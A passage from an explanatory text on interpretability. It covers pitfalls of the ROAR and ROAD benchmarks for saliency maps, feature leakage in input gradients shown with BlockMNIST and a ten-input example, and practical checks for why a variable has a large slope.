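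The shape of the removed area also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle from photographs of birds. Neither method uses any information about the model. When they removed half of each image, accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a bird's whole head.

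Blurring a saliency map also makes ROAR remove larger patches. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods across three data sets and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though it can't add information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with GradCAM's. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to rank whole objects for removal, so ROAR's bias toward larger patches may account for some of these two methods' success.

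A better ROAR score need not mean a better explanation, as an example adapted from Song and colleagues shows. Suppose an image has two pixels, where the first determines the label and the second is noise, and a badly trained model uses the second. An accurate map of this model highlights the second pixel, but removing that pixel doesn't reduce the accuracy of a newly trained network. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a better score, even though it does not depend on the model.

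ROAR has the opposite problem when inputs duplicate each other. If a model uses height in inches and the data also include height in centimetres, a network retrained without the inches can use the centimetres instead. Accuracy then stays the same, even though the original model used the removed variable. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) lists this among ROAR's pitfalls. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge it, and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are removed.

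The survey also describes ROAD, a variant of ROAR by Rong and colleagues that doesn't require retraining. They found that ROAR can rank methods differently depending on whether it removes the most or least relevant pixels first. ROAD doesn't fix the bias towards blurry maps, since blurring improved its scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

### Slopes where the evidence could have been

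In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

With ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the second network was more accurate whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. Simpler networks gave the expected result on photographs of house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST their gradient rankings were no better than random ones for most fractions of pixels kept.

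Adversarially trained networks did much better. They are trained on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, so they learn to resist such changes. Their large gradients marked the more informative pixels on all four data sets.

This comparison also relies on retraining, so Shah and colleagues built a data set in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other always contains the same kind of square pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

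Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The digit is in the top block of some images and the bottom block of others, so the network has to respond to both blocks. Its gradients for one image therefore also highlight the block where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit in the top block of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit.

We can see how this happens in a simplified version with ten inputs. One of the first five inputs is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are 0. The function

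x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

always returns the correct label. Its slope is 1 for each of the first five inputs, even though only one of them carries the label in any example. The slope is 0 for the other five, which never carry it. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have slopes of equal size in this way while separating the two classes by the largest possible margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this particular network, but a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way in their experiment.

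Suppose an adversary can change each input by up to 0.35. If x3 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, lowering the first five inputs by 0.35 each reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the prediction. A more robust function ignores small values, for example by adding up

max(0, x_i − 0.35) − max(0, −x_i − 0.35)

over the first five inputs. The same attack now reduces the output only from 0.65 to 0.3, so the prediction stays correct. In the original example, only x3 has a nonzero slope, because the other inputs lie in a flat part of the function. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained network also highlighted only the input with the label.

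The two functions give different answers for one example, but both use all five inputs, and λ is nonzero for each of them. In the simple sum, λ is 1 for each input. In the robust version, it is 1/5 if the label is equally likely to be in each position. So feature leakage misleads someone who reads the map of one image as a list of the pixels behind that prediction, but not someone who wants to know which variables the function uses across the data.

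Adversarial training also produces a different model, so it doesn't help to explain a network that is already in use.

### Telling the cases apart

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider attribution methods useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but not enough on their own to explain how a model works internally. Auditors have another reason to be cautious, because a developer can build a model whose explanations understate its use of a sensitive variable.

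When a variable has an unexpectedly large slope, the following checks can help to find out why:

| Possible reason | Check | Result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The data never vary in that direction | Retrain from several random starting points | The slope varies, but predictions on realistic data hardly do |
| All the logits share a function | Differentiate the log-odds instead of the logit | The slope is close to zero |
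| The function has small, rapid waves | Move the variable across its usual range | The output barely changes |
| The evidence is elsewhere in this example | Blank out the highlighted part, then put real evidence there | The output changes only in the second case |
| The map mostly shows the input | Compare it with the map of a network with random weights | The two maps look alike |

The most direct check is still to change the variable and run the model again, but the result depends on which new values we choose. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and we want to know whether it uses floor area for a two-bedroom house of 70 square metres. We can substitute the floor areas of other two-bedroom houses in the same district, perhaps 50 to 100 square metres, one at a time. If the predicted price changes, the model uses floor area for realistic houses. If the price changes only when we enter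 500 square metres, the model depends on floor area only at values outside the data.

For a classifier, we should measure changes in the probabilities, since the logits can all move together.

If the other inputs determine the variable exactly, we cannot substitute another realistic value while holding them fixed. For example, a house's total area may be the sum of the areas of its floors, which are also inputs. We can change the total and the floor areas together to see how the model responds to a larger house, and change the total alone to see how it responds to inconsistent records.
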